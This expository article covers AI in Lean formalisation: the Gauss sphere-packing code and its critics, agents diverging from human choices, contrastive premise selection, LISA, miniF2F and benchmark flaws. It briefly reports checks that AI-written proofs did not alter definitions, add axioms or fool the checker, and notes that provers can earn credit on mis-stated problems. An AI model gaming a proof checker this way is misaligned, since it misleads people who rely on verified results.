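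Lean users were impressed by the result but unhappy with the code. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, a thread opened by Poiroux (2025), David Renshaw listed lemmas that duplicated others or followed trivially from mathlib. Filippo Nuccio searched for the two keywords Lean users rely on to define new mathematical structures and found neither. Wrenna Robson called the design "nearly useless in and of itself", but thought better training could fix it. Morrison wanted to see whether Gauss could repair its proofs when Lean and mathlib changed. Poiroux conceded that the blueprint was unusually fine-grained, but did not respond in the thread to the complaints about duplication and missing abstractions.

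### Sphere packing

The disagreement grew sharper over a project that Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska had launched in 2024. They were formalising Viazovska's proof that a particular arrangement of spheres is the densest possible in eight dimensions. The team welcomed AI, and in autumn 2025 Math, Inc. reported that Gauss had filled 30 gaps in the team's code. The company contributed some of these proofs and then stopped communicating. Han met Hariharan in Pittsburgh on 30 January 2026 and, according to the maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project, said that "Gauss... finished it", referring to the eight-dimensional case.

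Gauss took five days. It started from the team's blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean and expanded the code to 80,000 lines, which a later pass cut to 60,000 (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*). In Hariharan's (2026) thread *Discussion for Autoformalization*, Poiroux wrote that this time the company gave no mathematical hints and did not change the blueprint. So within five months, Gauss no longer needed people to split up difficult steps, though it still relied on them for the concepts. Chris Birkbeck, a team member, believed that humans had written all the key definitions.

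Hariharan, Poiroux and colleagues describe the code's faults in detail. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2 or special cases of results already in mathlib. Gauss also introduced many small definitions without the supporting lemmas others would need to use them. Birkbeck found one that repeated a mathlib definition in a less general form.

Avigad, who is Hariharan's doctoral adviser, thought that the formalisation by itself was "close to worthless". Avigad (2026) explains in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that nobody had doubted the theorem. The team wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work, and it feared that nobody would bother to improve the code once the company had declared the job done. In response, the company agreed to a joint announcement crediting the team and promised to help clean up the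 code. Poiroux told Scientific American, in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, that the company had been too excited to think through the consequences and would "definitely be more careful in the future".

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that cleaning up Gauss's code proved more trouble than it was worth, and that it was better to discard it and redo the work, "still with ample help from AI". They accuse Math, Inc. of having "tried to hijack" the project. Commelin is a co-author, so two of the people who had welcomed GPT-f in 2021 were now among the company's critics. They still accepted AI assistance, but objected to a company choosing the goal, working in secret and leaving others with code they could not use.

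Asher (2026) argues in *Formalize everything, now!* that autoformalisation already works at scale and that people should use it now to build a library of all known mathematics. Avigad and colleagues share that aim but think a bad formalisation of a known result is worse than none, partly because it could discourage people from formalising it properly.

### Who chooses the next step?

With `gptf`, the user chose the goal and the model suggested a tactic for it. An agent can choose its own goals. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) tested how agents choose them. They replayed the history of nine Lean projects, told three AI models at each point to take the next step, and compared the results with what people had done.

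The agents mostly worked on places marked `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Between 59% and 92% of the definitions they modified contained one, compared with 19% for people. People were also at least eight times as likely to delete definitions, which is part of reorganising a library. Some of this difference may come from the instruction, since the agents had no other guidance and a `sorry` is the clearest sign of unfinished work. The models were also older than the best ones now available. Still, the pattern resembles the complaints that Gauss filled in missing proofs and left the reorganising to others.

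A finished proof has a different value when the theorem is new. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the model at first, but then "Claude began to leave me in awe", he says in a quotation in Giella (2026), *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the Lean version of the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Correctness mattered more here than for sphere packing because nobody had known whether the hypothesis was true.

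Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean needs tests beyond running the code before anyone relies on it. The sphere-packing team had run several on Gauss's code, confirming that Gauss had not altered their definitions, that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and that no obvious programming trick had fooled the checker.

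## What did Han's work at AITP 2021 add?

Avigad had asked for help finding theorems he would need several steps later. Han co-authored three items for AITP in September 2021, and one dealt with a closely related problem, premise selection, which means choosing which earlier results in a large library a new proof will need. Han, Tao Xu, Polu, Arvind Neelakantan and Alec Radford studied it for informal mathematics, the mixture of ordinary language and symbols found in textbooks. The other two items concerned formal proofs. LISA applied language models to another proof assistant, Isabelle, and miniF2F provided the same test problems for several proof assistants.

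### Ranking results for a proof

Rolle's theorem, for example, states that if a function f is continuous from a to b, has a derivative everywhere in between, and takes the same value at a and b, then its derivative is zero somewhere between them. *NaturalProofs* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reprints a textbook proof that relies on two earlier results. One is that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a maximum and a minimum (the extreme value theorem). The other is that the derivative is zero at a maximum or minimum inside the interval. Given only the statement of Rolle's theorem, a premise selector should rank both results near the top of its library.

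It should rank the intermediate value theorem lower. That theorem states that a continuous function takes every value between f(a) and f(b). It shares much of its vocabulary with Rolle's theorem, so a search for matching words could easily put it first, but the proof doesn't use it.

Contrastive training teaches a model to separate the two kinds of result. The model turns each statement into a vector, a list of numbers, and combines two vectors into a score s for how well a result fits a theorem. Take a theorem x, a result r that its proof uses, and some results r′ that it does not use. Training adjusts the model to reduce

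`loss = −log( exp(s(x, r)) / (exp(s(x, r)) + Σ exp(s(x, r′))) )`

where Σ adds up the terms for all the unused results. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, as r outscores the others. The scores below are invented, with Rolle's theorem as x and one unused result.

| | Score of the extreme value theorem | Score of the intermediate value theorem | Fraction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
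| Before training | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| After training | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In effect, training pulls the vector for Rolle's theorem towards the extreme value theorem and pushes it away from the intermediate value theorem.

Welleck and colleagues used this loss for one of their own models, and Han's team probably used something very similar. Li, Sun and colleagues write in *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024) that Han's team fine-tuned on large collections of informal mathematics with a contrastive objective, which the survey traces to a 2018 paper by Aäron van den Oord and colleagues.

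PACT's model wrote out the next lemma's name, so it depended on names it had seen. A contrastive model compares the statements themselves, so in principle it can rank a result newly added to the library, though it may do so badly if the concept is new.

### How much does it help?

It is unclear how well the method worked for Han's team. AITP asked for two-page, non-archival abstracts, and later papers mention the team's abstract only in passing. Li and colleagues give it half a sentence, and *NaturalProver* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites it in a list of work on retrieving premises. Neither paper reports the team's data, baselines or success rate.

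The nearest evidence comes from *NaturalProofs*, which AITP scheduled directly before the contrastive talk. It is not known whether Han's team used the same data. The collection has about 32,000 theorems with proofs and 14,000 definitions, taken from two ordinary textbooks, an online textbook of algebraic geometry and the website ProofWiki. For each theorem, a model had to find an average of about six references among 46,000 candidates. Welleck and colleagues tested only on theorems that no other proof in the collection cites, so no test theorem could have appeared as a reference during training. The random split in the PACT tests did not rule this out. The neural models beat older search methods on sources like those in the training data, but generalised poorly to other sources.

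*NaturalProver* then tested whether finding references helps a model write informal proofs. It fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, and 15 mathematics students at the University of Washington judged the results. The retrieved references came from a model in *NaturalProofs*, not from Han's model.

| What the model received besides the theorem | Useful proofs | Correct proofs | References that did not exist |
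|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 13% | 17.9% |
| Titles of 20 retrieved references | 32% | 24% | 2.3% |
| Titles of the references in the human proof | 35% | 24% | 1.6% |
| The same titles, plus a search favouring proofs that use them | 45% | 32% | 1.7% |

Retrieved references helped almost as much as those from the human proof, even though the retriever made many mistakes. Apparently the model could ignore some of the bad suggestions. The success rates are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose theorems whose proofs they could sketch from the title alone.

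One test theorem states that a set with a single point is not "dense-in-itself", meaning it has an isolated point. Without references, GPT-3 cited a theorem that does not exist. With the human proof's references and the extra search, the model cited a real result, that the point of a one-point set is isolated, and finished the proof in two lines.

### Premise selection inside Lean

A list of informal theorems would have been of limited use to Avigad, who needed the names of results in mathlib. Later researchers applied contrastive training to Lean directly. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, a 2025 paper, describes LeanPremise, which learns from pairs of a tactic state and a premise. During training, the premises paired with other states serve as wrong answers for a given state. Some may also be right for that state, because two proofs can use the same lemma, so the loss excludes those.

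The researchers also tried pairing each state with only the premises needed to finish the proof from there. In preliminary experiments, this worked worse than pairing it with every premise in the theorem's proof. A selector trained on whole proofs comes close to what Avigad asked for, since it can suggest a lemma well before the step that needs it.

LeanPremise runs inside Lean and can rank premises that were not in its training library. Its developers report that Lean Copilot's selector also ran in Lean but could not handle new premises. Handling them matters to people who write mathlib, because much of their work depends on lemmas they have just added.

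A more recent selector, *DAPS* (2026), also uses a contrastive loss, but compares groups of premises and takes account of how results depend on one another. It can start from a question in ordinary language, which another component first translates into formal language. This connects the informal mathematics of Han's talk to the formal library that Lean users work with. These similarities don't show that Han's abstract influenced the later tools, since contrastive training was already widely used.

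### LISA

Albert Jiang, Wenda Li, Han and Yuhuai Wu did for Isabelle roughly what LeanStep had done for Lean. They built an environment that let a program run an Isabelle proof one step at a time, extracted proofs from Isabelle's libraries, and trained a language model to predict the next step. The model proved about a third of the test theorems.

The dataset, now known as PISA, contains 183,000 theorems, according to *Baldur* (2023). That is nearly ten times as many as LeanStep drew its tactic steps from. PISA became a standard test for Isabelle provers, including Baldur, which writes a whole proof at once instead of one step at a time.

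Premise selection soon turned out to matter here too. On a poster for *Thor*, their next system, Jiang, Li, Wu and others called it a "bottleneck" for language models. Thor's language model writes most of a proof, but where a step depends on finding the right library results, it can call Sledgehammer, Isabelle's tool for choosing premises and passing the goal to automatic provers. Using the language model and Sledgehammer within the same proof let Thor prove 8.2% more of the test problems than the two did when the team ran them separately and pooled their successes.

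*Magnushammer* replaced Sledgehammer's premise selection with a contrastively trained model. It proved 59.5% of the theorems in the PISA test set, whose data came from LISA, compared with 38.3% for Sledgehammer. Combining it with a language model raised the best result on PISA from 57.0% to 71.0%, with a quarter of the parameters. These figures are the strongest evidence here that contrastive premise selection helps tools find formal proofs.

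### miniF2F

Kunhao Zheng, Han and Polu made success rates from different proof assistants easier to compare by stating the same problems in several systems. Their benchmark has 488 problems from school competitions, the International Mathematical Olympiad and mathematics courses, split evenly between development and testing. At first only the Metamath and Lean versions were complete.

One problem, from the 1959 Olympiad, is to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is always in lowest terms. In Lean, the goal is to show that the greatest common divisor of 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 equals 1. The proof relies on noticing that 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1, so any common divisor must divide 1. Competition problems often depend on an idea like this, and their proofs use less of mathlib than the proofs of mathlib's own theorems do.

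With one attempt per problem, GPT-f proved 24.6% of the test problems in Lean but only 1.3% in Metamath. Zheng, Han and Polu attributed much of the gap to Lean's powerful tactics, some of which can finish algebra or arithmetic in one step. In Metamath, the prover had to write out every detail. Using the same problems in both systems made the comparison fairer, but the scores still depended on the proof assistant's tools as well as the model.

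### Learning from its own proofs

Polu, Han, Zheng and colleagues improved on the Lean result in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022). They used expert iteration, which alternates between searching for proofs and training on them:

1. The model searches for proofs of a collection of formal statements.
2. Lean checks the attempts, and the software keeps the successful proofs.
3. The model trains on those proofs along with its earlier data.
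4. The improved model searches again, including for proofs of the statements it failed to prove before.

This method requires statements but no human proofs, so it eased the shortage of training data that PACT had tried to overcome. It works best when the statements range from easy to hard. For example, a model that proves a² + b² ≥ 2ab from (a − b)² ≥ 0, and then trains on that proof, has a better chance of proving a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca, which follows from three such squares. The "curriculum" in the title is this progression, which the model works through without anyone ordering the problems.

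Li and colleagues explain that the system also learned to predict the size of the proof a goal would need, and used the prediction to guide its search. For the benchmark, the team added more than 300 competition-style problems stated in Lean by hand. The success rate on miniF2F's test problems rose from 24.6% to 29.6% with one attempt per problem, and reached 36.6% with 64 attempts. The team also found that alternating search with training proved far more than search alone for the same amount of computing.

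The proofs remained short. Welleck and colleagues cite this work when they observe that formal provers of the time could usually chain only two or three non-trivial steps.

Writing statements by hand was still slow. Later in 2022, Wu, Jiang, Li and colleagues had language models translate competition problems into Isabelle. The models translated 25.3% of them perfectly. Training a prover on the translated problems raised the best miniF2F result from 29.6% to 35.2%. Even some of the faulty translations could be useful for training, since a mistranslated statement can still have a correct proof.

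### High scores and faulty statements

In 2025 ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved 99.6% of the miniF2F test problems in Lean, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best systems. Seed-Prover used much more compute than the provers of 2022, and the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from better models.

A faulty statement does more harm in a test than in training, because a prover can get credit for solving the wrong problem. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh found that more than half of the benchmark's problems had a Lean statement that did not fully match the ordinary-language version. Some of the formal statements were simpler than the original problems.

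They also tried a harder test, in which AI systems read each problem in ordinary language, stated it in Lean and then proved it. A proof counted only if it answered the original question. The best combination of models solved about 36% of the problems. After the researchers corrected the benchmark, the best result was 70%.
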